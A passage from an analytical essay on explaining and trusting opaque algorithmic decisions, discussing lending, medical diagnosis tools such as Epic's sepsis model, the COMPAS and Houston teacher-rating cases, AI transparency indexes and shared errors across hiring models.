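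This is a serious problem for anyone who wants full explanations everywhere. How many decisions it affects depends on how many are open-ended. A lender knows from the start that it wants borrowers who will repay, even if it has to discover what predicts repayment. A welfare agency applies criteria written by a legislature. Vredenburgh's demands are also strictest where an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements, and those decisions tend to have stated rules. The objection is stronger in hiring, where she already allows vaguer explanations.

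It isn't clear that explainable systems have to be less accurate at ordinary prediction. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that several studies looked for a consistent trade-off between explainability and accuracy and did not find one. Cordasco and Véliz's claim is about decisions with no fixed criteria, so these studies don't refute it.

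Buijsman also points out that, even if there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, we should count how many people end up with the right decision after any corrections. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans that they would all repay. A black-box model wrongly refuses 50, and none of them can show the mistake. A simpler rule wrongly refuses 70, but they can see its reasons, and some win on appeal. If more than 20 of them win, the simpler rule leaves fewer good borrowers without loans. These numbers are invented, and real ones would vary, but comparing only the first decisions leaves out the corrections that explanations are meant to allow.

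### If officials can't explain themselves either

Human decision-makers are also often bad at giving the real reasons for their decisions. A loan officer may reject an applicant because he dislikes her manner, but sincerely say it was because she hadn't been in her job long. If people don't reliably know why they decided as they did, it seems unfair to require a true account of how a machine reached its result.

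How accurate an explanation must be depends on what it is for. Buijsman observes that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something to judge. When a trial judge writes out her reasons, an appeal court can ask whether they support the verdict without knowing her actual thinking. Vredenburgh agrees that accountability does not usually require knowing a decision-maker's actual motives. She cites American discrimination law, under which a suspicious statistical pattern in hiring can oblige an employer to justify its practice, whatever its managers' motives were.

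So the right can survive the failings of human officials if it is a right to good reasons for a decision, rather than to a history of how the decision came about. But the bank may then be able to give the applicant those reasons while its model stays opaque. It could tell her its limit, why it has one, and how well its estimates have matched actual defaults. That would satisfy part of what Vredenburgh asks, but it would not tell the applicant whether the estimate was right for her.

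An applicant whom a bank refuses credit needs some way to challenge the decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that she can understand the refusal perfectly and still be unable to contest it. If the bank cites "insufficient credit history", she can't check how it assessed that history or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, mainly to see whether the people affected had obtained evidence about the system. Among the finished cases, they succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none.

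The gap is much too large to take at face value. Stewart warns that it almost certainly reflects which cases get to court, and one person did all the coding. In borderline cases he also counted people as having some evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases. The failures are more instructive, because they show that evidence does not help people whose complaint the law does not recognize. In six disputes with online platforms, the people affected had full evidence and still lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

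Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own files and see whether the result changes. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, with a limit on the number of tries. The car buyer could then enter eight years in her job, find that she would no longer be refused, and use that result in an appeal.

A good appeal would make explanations nearly unnecessary for mistakes of fact. Someone who can see her file, correct it and have a person decide again hardly needs to know how the model works. But if she objects to the reasoning, she can't argue against reasons that nobody has given her. Vredenburgh thinks explanations and appeals are each useless without the other. People can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal if there is no appeal, and they won't know whether to appeal if they have no explanation.

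Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the decision rather than of the model. He describes a health insurer that uses an AI system to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the insurer pays it automatically, and the customer has no complaint. Every other claim goes to an employee, who assesses it without any help from the AI. A customer whose claim fails can then get reasons from the person who rejected it. The arrangement saves less money than full automation, since the insurer still pays someone to examine every claim it might refuse. It also depends on the employee assessing the claim independently, which may be difficult for someone who knows that the system did not approve it.

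## The view that tested reliability is enough

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2019 essay that medicine should judge machine learning the way most people judge the drugs they take, by whether they work rather than how. He thinks good tests can justify a hospital's use of a system that nobody can explain, and that a general rule against such systems would harm patients.

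### Why London distrusts good explanations

London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer knows which forces act on a bridge and can calculate what a heavier load would do to it, so it is reasonable to ask for her reasons. London thinks critics of opaque models expect medicine to work the same way, but that it mostly doesn't. Doctors have used lithium to steady people's moods for half a century without being sure why it works.

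He traces the point to Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with only a theory. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy can feed a patient well, while someone who knows that lean meat is healthy can't do so without knowing which meats are lean.

Theories have also misled doctors badly. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, reasoning that removing as much tissue as possible would leave less cancer to come back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another theory, also wrong, led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because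 the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though somebody had a reason to expect each of them to work. Some fail because of side effects or cost, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often those reasons were wrong. But it suggests that a convincing account of how a drug should work is, by itself, weak evidence that it will.

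London even sees a danger in readable models, because people may mistake a pattern for a cause. One hospital model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance that the patient would be readmitted. A doctor can read that line and still have no idea what to do about it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", since a less accurate model misses more disease. (Whether simpler models really are less accurate is a separate dispute.)

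These examples show that an explanation can't replace a test, but not that it adds nothing once the test results are in. London needs something close to the second claim to conclude that a hospital loses little by going without an explanation.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and they list four kinds of evidence that would entitle an oncologist to trust it.

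Developers can compare the doses a system recommends with known answers and experimental data. They can also test its robustness by checking whether a result reflects the disease or a quirk of the model. If the dose doubles when a nurse rounds the patient's weight to the nearest kilogram, the dose reflects such a quirk. Hospitals can look at the record of similar systems, including their failures, and specialists can judge whether the results make sense.

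Durán and Jongsma prefer this evidence to post-hoc explanations, because a doctor who relies on an explanation needs some reason to think it matches what the model did. They aren't entirely consistent about transparency. They say their theory does not require it, but later describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

"Most of the time" is also a low standard. A system that got nine in ten chemotherapy doses right would meet the definition and would kill people. How reliable a system has to be depends on how much harm its errors do and how well the alternative performs, neither of which can be determined from the theory.

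The case for relying on specialists is also getting weaker. Durán and Jongsma wrote in 2021 that no automated system equalled an expert's knowledge and experience. If a system now diagnoses better than doctors do, a doctor's doubts about a surprising result are weaker evidence that the result is wrong.

### What it would cost to refuse

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system works through a case in steps. MAI-DxO chooses questions for the patient, orders tests, and revises its list of possible diseases as results come in. It does this by having a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis.

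The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses difficult and instructive cases. The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. General physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and in 22% when they couldn't, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

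If those rates held in hospitals, banning the system would mean 47 more wrong or missing diagnoses in every 100 of the hardest cases, and 33 more in every 100 emergency cases. That is a very large number of errors to accept in order to be able to follow the reasoning.

A doctor could read the panel's discussion, but it may not match what produced the result, as with the bank chatbot's reply. She could often check the answer anyway. In one case from an earlier version of the study, the system asked a simulated patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal about drinking hand sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and a laboratory test confirmed it. Once the test is back, it hardly matters how the system arrived at the question.

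The simulation left a lot untested, however. The "patients" were case files, and a language model answered questions from each file and made up plausible results for any test the file didn't mention. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and miss follow-up tests. Every patient in the journal's cases was also ill, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in a healthy person. The physicians worked alone, although in practice a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. And since the simulation didn't include treatment, the scores don't measure whether patients would recover more often.

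Microsoft was also testing its own product, and the title of the announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests that the company is not neutral. It plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those that physicians make independently, but hasn't given a start date.

Another team came closer to ordinary practice by giving an OpenAI model the records of emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of 76 cases, against 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't attribute the smaller lead to more realistic conditions alone.

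A model that performs well by itself does not necessarily improve the performance of the people who use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the evidence on whether language models improve physicians' performance as mixed. In one randomized study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A hospital that plans to have doctors use a system therefore needs to test how well they perform with it.

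### What an average hides

Suppose a system is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Its accuracy for everyone else, a, must satisfy

0.95 = (0.05 × 0.70) + (0.95 × a)

which gives a = 0.915/0.95, or about 96.3%.

| | Patients | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 350 | 96.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

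Members of the group are about eight times as likely as other patients to get a wrong result, and 30% of all errors affect them. Most patients and doctors would find the system slightly more accurate than advertised. A system could even reach 95% accuracy by being right about everyone outside the group and wrong about everyone in it.

Reporting accuracy for each group is the obvious remedy, but an ordinary test may include too few people from this group to give a reliable figure. A test on 1,000 typical patients would include about 50 of them. If the true accuracy for the group were 70%, the measured figure could easily fall anywhere from 57% to 83%. Testers would have to deliberately recruit more people from the group.

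People who test a model also have to know which groups to check. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 possible groups, and no hospital can test a model on all of them. Someone who knows only the model's average performance has to guess which to test. Understanding how the model works therefore helps even someone who cares only about reliability. A dermatologist who knows that a skin-cancer model relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, for example, would test it on dark skin first.

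### When the cases change

A test also measures reliability only on the kind of cases it used. Later cases may differ, as they did when loggers cleared the forest above the flood-prone town. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen in two main ways. If x is what the hospital records about a patient and y is the outcome, the mix of patients, P(x), can change, or the chance of the outcome for a given kind of patient, P(y|x), can change.

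Suppose the system from the table moves to a hospital where the hard-to-diagnose group makes up 30% of patients instead of 5%. Its accuracy falls to (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.70 × 0.963), or about 88%. The model is unchanged and as accurate as before for each group, but its overall error rate has more than doubled. Anyone with the results for each group could have predicted this.

A change in P(y|x) is harder to foresee. When a new treatment makes a deadly infection survivable, the same patient record indicates a lower risk. The model keeps predicting the old risk until someone refits it.

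A model's alarms also become less reliable when a disease becomes rarer. Suppose a model catches 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are sick, it raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. If only 20 in 1,000 are sick, it raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16% are right. A nurse who sees about five false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the alarms.

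Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, where doctors had helped to train it, and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Acting on a model's predictions can cause a shift. In a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, researchers had fitted models to hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model fitted to the same records contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

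London replies that the prediction was correct about who dies under standard care, which was the question the records could answer. The mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing it on that decision. I think that is right, but it leaves out how anyone would have noticed the mistake.

 The network's accuracy gave no warning, and the researchers became suspicious because a doctor could read the other model's rule.

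### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model built by Epic, a medical-records software company, to warn them which patients were developing sepsis. The company reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

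Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher risk score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

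Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Outsiders had trouble investigating this because the model was a trade secret. But hospitals that relied on Epic's figures were relying on a test that used different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients' records before using it. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and it was close to chance for predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of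 the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

A tool with a weak score can still be useful, though. Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomized trial of Epic's warnings in a Cleveland emergency department and reported that patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the warnings. So a hospital can't tell from a ranking score whether a tool will help patients.

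### Doctors who can't explain

Some critics think a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis fails her patient even when the diagnosis is right. The patient can't weigh the advice, and it seems unfair to hold the doctor responsible for a result she doesn't understand.

Durán and Jongsma reply that reliability justifies believing a result, but is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and even a perfectly accurate risk estimate would not show which is right. The doctor still has to make that choice and can explain it to the parents.

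They make a similar point about patients' autonomy. A system that recommends whatever adds the most years of life will serve a patient badly if she cares more about avoiding pain, even if she can read every step. She needs a list of options with their risks, and a doctor to discuss them with.

On responsibility, they compare the algorithm to an MRI scanner, which doctors use and take responsibility for without fully understanding it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because other people do understand the scanner. Still, a doctor can fairly be held responsible for relying on a system if someone has given her honest evidence of how well it works.

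Relying on an opaque system is harder when the doctor disagrees with it. If a colleague saw a tumour that she couldn't see, she would ask him to point to it. With an opaque system, she can only compare its record with her own. It is usually best to follow whichever has the better record, but the records don't show whether this patient is an exception. An accurate explanation might. London can accept that lacking one is a real loss and still think that worse diagnoses would be a greater loss.

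His argument also fits medicine better than lending. A patient and her doctor want the same thing, so a more accurate system serves them both. A bank may be content with a model that is accurate enough to make money, but the model's average accuracy does not help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses.

### What a test has to include

London wants regulators to treat a model somewhat like a drug, approving it for stated tasks and discouraging untested uses. He wants developers to test the model on data from varied settings and find the conditions under which it fails. Before doctors rely on it, a trial should compare it with current care and measure results that matter to patients.

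Epic's experience suggests that people with no stake in the product should run some of these tests, and that each hospital should check the model on its own patients. The results should be reported separately for each group, with enough people in each for the figure to be reliable. An approval should also name the kinds of patients the tests covered, so that a hospital with different patients knows it can't rely on those tests.

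Testing has to continue after approval because patients and treatments change, and a retrained model needs new tests. A hospital that measures accuracy once a year could use a broken model for eleven months before anyone finds out.

Some decisions prevent people from collecting the evidence that would test them. The lender that turned down the car buyer over her 12% risk will never learn whether she would have repaid. It can count defaults only among the people it accepts and has almost no evidence about the rest, so its figures may look excellent while it refuses thousands of good borrowers. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting some losses.

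## The view that corporate secrecy and ownership are the problem

The tests that London wants depend on access, which Epic limited by keeping its sepsis model secret. Some critics think this is typical, and that people can't explain the results that affect them mainly because a company has chosen to hide the explanation and profits from hiding it.

The law professor Frank Pasquale made this case in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit bureaus, search engines and banks. He argues that such companies learn more and more about people while revealing very little about themselves. They can keep their secrets in several ways, none of which requires a neural network. They can protect information with locks and passwords, or use the law by claiming a trade secret or making staff sign confidentiality agreements. If an outsider wins the right to look, they can bury the important information,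 for instance by answering a request for documents with thirty million pages.

Companies profit from keeping a formula secret because rivals can't copy it and customers it turns down will struggle to prove it is unfair. Complexity can also be profitable. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks earned fees by selling bundles of mortgages so complex that few buyers could tell what they were worth.

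Pasquale is therefore suspicious of companies that call their systems too complex for anyone to understand. In a 2016 essay he quotes the head of the lender Affirm, who answered "I wouldn't know" when asked why it had made a particular loan. Even if that is true, Pasquale says, a person can still read a list of the data used in the decision. He doesn't want health records in his credit score, and an inspector could check for them without understanding the model. Lawmakers could also deny some licences to banks that can't explain their decisions to customers.

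Reading the list won't catch everything, as he partly concedes. A lender that never sees a health record may still infer an illness from what someone buys at a pharmacy.

### Two secret formulas in court

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a chart from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

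Loomis asked for a new sentence, partly because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighed the facts about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that his report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, and that he could have disputed any of the answers. It also accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

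Checking the answers would have caught a clerk's mistake but not a bad formula. If Northpointe gave arrests too much weight, an accurate list of arrests would not reveal it. The court did order future reports to carry warnings, including that the company had invoked trade secrecy and that nobody had yet tested the tool's accuracy on people in Wisconsin. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer had said he didn't design the tool for sentencing.

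The judges knew little more about COMPAS than Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. But the court was partly responsible, because it had refused, over Abrahamson's objection, Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

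Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that is right, Wisconsin could have used a short formula without losing accuracy. This is the best support the case gives Pasquale, because the secrecy had nothing to do with the difficulty of the problem.

Teachers in Houston did better in court. From 2011 to 2015 their school district rated them with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has raised her pupils' test scores. It compares the pupils' progress with the state average and divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance. A teacher whose pupils made 4.02 points less progress than average, with a standard error of 2, would have scored −2.01, which put her in the lowest of five groups. With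 a gap of 3.98 points, she would have scored −1.99 and stayed out of that group. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS refused to show its algorithms even to the district, which neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to check them. When teachers asked why the district couldn't recalculate a wrong score, it said that it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

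In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers pursue their claim that this procedure was unfair. The judge compared them to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test and won them back because no samples were left to retest. He did not order SAS to reveal anything, and wrote that if a public agency can't treat people fairly while using a secret algorithm, it should drop the policy and let the company keep its secret. The district later settled and, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union, agreed not to dismiss a teacher over a score that she could not independently test or challenge.

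The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". By his reasoning, a district may use a crude measure to dismiss a teacher as long as she can check it.

Loomis could check what went into his score, but a Houston teacher couldn't, because her score depended on the results of pupils all over Texas. Houston had also made low scores an official ground for dismissal, whereas the Wisconsin judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence on Loomis without the score.

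*Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, proposes that courts weigh trade secrets against the public interest, as they already do with other kinds of intellectual property. European judges have since begun to weigh trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

### What AI companies disclose

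COMPAS and EVAAS predate foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the fullest record of what the companies that build these models keep secret. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it three times since 2023.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators included whether a company disclosed its five largest sources of licensed data, the computing power used for its final training run, and its five largest government contracts. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

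The 17-point drop in the average score can't be read as an equal fall in openness, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them stricter, and scored a different group of companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, also reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%, so the team had to compile six of the 13 itself. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so the average partly measures companies' willingness to do so.

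Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about subjects such as training data and computing power. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model. That should worry even people who care only about reliability, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones.

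The project scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4. Both companies have since replaced those models, and the newer ones might score differently.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about the other companies, because IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model and has less to lose if rivals learn its methods. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, a large hospital group or a government could get answers that an individual can't.

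### How one owner's fault spreads

Secrecy does more harm when a few companies own the models everyone else uses. Suppose a company trains a model on records that are wrong about some group of people. Only the company can examine the records to find the fault at its source. Outsiders can test the finished model, but they have to guess what to test for.

When an organization buys a model and uses it to make decisions, it cannot answer people who complain, because it never had the information they need. Houston's teachers asked the school district about their scores, and the district could only refer them to a company that would not answer. Complaints therefore never reach anyone who could fix the model.

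Over time the deployer comes to depend on the seller. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later the state still had not finished checking whether it worked there. Houston couldn't correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis. An agency can drop the product, as Houston did in 2016, but this gets harder once it has reorganized its work around the product and lost the staff who could do the work without it.

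A fault in a model affects every company that uses it. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a good applicant is rejected by all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use the same model, and it wrongly rejects the same applicants every time, the chance is 30%.

A partly shared fault is nearly as bad. Suppose every employer's model misjudges the same 15% of good applicants, perhaps because they have a gap in their work history, and the models' other mistakes are independent.

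| Mistakes | Wrongly rejected by any one employer | Wrongly rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Half shared | 30% | 15% |
| All shared | 30% | 30% |

Each employer has the same error rate in all three cases, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find no difference between the cases. Yet in the last case, nearly a third of good applicants can't get a job from any of the ten employers.

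The market for hiring software is concentrated enough to make this a practical concern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 figures showing that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used the same vendor, HireVue. Further up the supply chain, Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive well over half of the world's spending on rented computing power. Seven AI companies account for more than 35% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). That figure does not measure their control over data. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how much data each company holds, because data are among the things these companies disclose least.

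### Do employers really share mistakes?

The hiring vendor pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its recommendations on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics fitted a model to the game results of at least 50 people already doing that job. Based on these models, it recommended against about 42% of applications, and employers typically rejected those.

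Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none, compared with fewer than 2 in 10,000 by the same rough calculation. These calculations ignore differences between jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for the differences and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than expected by chance. They also examined an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms with no common vendor, and found that the number rejected everywhere was about what would be expected by chance.

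Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so different models could assess an applicant on the same results. This was more common than being assessed twice by exactly the same model, which happened to few applicants. Someone who played badly while she had flu might be judged on those results by one employer after another for most of a year.

When researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

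Employers who buy from different companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the strongest pattern was that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, regardless of which company built the models.

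Random guessing is too low a standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose the same ones too. The test's official answers also contain errors, and where they do, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. That would make accurate models in particular appear to share mistakes.

One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. An employer that bought both for variety might have been buying much the same model twice, and could not have learned this from what the companies published.

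Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. A high rate of exclusion doesn't by itself mean that the models made mistakes, because twenty firms that judged perfectly would all have picked the same quarter and left out the other 75%.

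The same problem affects a more recent experiment. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of candidates whom at least nine models usually passed over rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers want. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the share passed over by at least nine models was 20.1% among candidates over 45 and 14.5% among equally qualified candidates under 35.

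Nobody has yet measured the most important figure, the share of good applicants who are wrongly rejected by every real employer they apply to. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent information about which applicants would have done the job well. Still, merit can't explain the age gap, which appeared across ten companies in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. Breaking up the largest AI companies might not remove the gap, because developers use much of the same public text and similar methods, so models with different owners can have similar faults.

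Applicants may also be better off on average. Bommasani and colleagues worry about people whom every employer rejects, but others point out that employers still have to fill their vacancies. If employers all want the same people, those people can choose between offers, though some other applicants still get none.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and media, argued in a 2016 paper, *Seeing without Knowing*, that disclosure often doesn't solve the problems blamed on corporate secrecy. They think calls for transparency assume too easily that someone who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to hold its owner to account. A company can disclose so much that nobody finds the important part, and someone who does understand a fault may have no power to get it fixed.

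The Houston case supports them, because the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher could get and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

Ananny and Crawford suggest looking across a system, at how it works with the people and institutions around it, as well as inside it. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they learned about shared rejections by following the same applicants from one employer to the next. No employer could have done this alone, and examining a single model would not have revealed the shared rejections. But the researchers needed the company's records, so the argument changes what critics should ask companies to disclose without excusing companies from disclosure. Pasquale largely agrees, since he wants regulators to control the results of these systems as well as inspect the data.

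### The companies' reasons

Companies have better reasons for secrecy than Pasquale's critics of business sometimes acknowledge. A firm that spends years on a formula may lose its investment if a rival can copy it. Training data can also contain personal information. A Houston teacher, for example, would have needed students' test results to recalculate her own score. Secrecy can also improve security, because someone who has a model's fitted numbers can more easily find inputs that fool it, such as the altered photograph of a cat that Google's classifier labeled as guacamole.

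These reasons justify limiting who sees what, but not keeping everything from everyone. An auditor can examine a formula under a confidentiality agreement, as the teachers' expert examined SAS's code. A company can name its five largest sources of data without handing over anyone's records. Fear of imitation is also a weak reason to keep COMPAS secret if four facts predict arrests as well as it does.

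Companies also keep their data sources secret because publishing them would make lawsuits easier to bring, though they mention this reason less often. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had used. Pymetrics took a similar risk when it gave Bommasani and colleagues its records with no right to change or block what they wrote. The researchers reported that some of Pymetrics's models put Black and Asian applicants at a disadvantage. They worry that other vendors will learn from this not to cooperate, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

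### Models that anyone can download

Some developers now release much of what Pasquale accuses companies of hiding. They publish open-weight models, which means anyone can download the fitted numbers and run the model. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to the developer, and the developer can't change the model without the hospital knowing. Researchers can test it as often as they like. Bone and colleagues could compare models before and after post-training only because ten developers had released both versions.

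Developers who release a model's weights seldom release its training data. In the Transparency Index, the five companies with open-weight models outscored the other eight on average, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26. Someone who downloads one of their models and measures a bias in it can't look up the training records that may have caused it.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, goes further with its Olmo models by publishing the training data and versions of the model from different stages of training. Bone and colleagues used those versions to trace most of the bias against older candidates to one step, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. The same step did the most to improve the model's judgement of qualifications, so leaving it out to reduce the bias would also make the model worse at judging candidates.

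If a model is free to download and good enough, thousands of employers may adopt it and reject the same people, even though no company controls how those employers use it. If someone then finds a fault in the model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

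## Whether people catch errors in unexplained results

A fault in a model can be corrected only if somebody notices it. Banks, hospitals and public agencies usually promise human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or stop a system's decisions. At the bank that refused the car buyer, this person might be a clerk who reviews the network's refusals before the letters go out. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people in that position catch mistakes.

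### Two ways to go wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result and discount evidence against it, leads people to accept wrong advice. The opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, leads them to reject correct advice.

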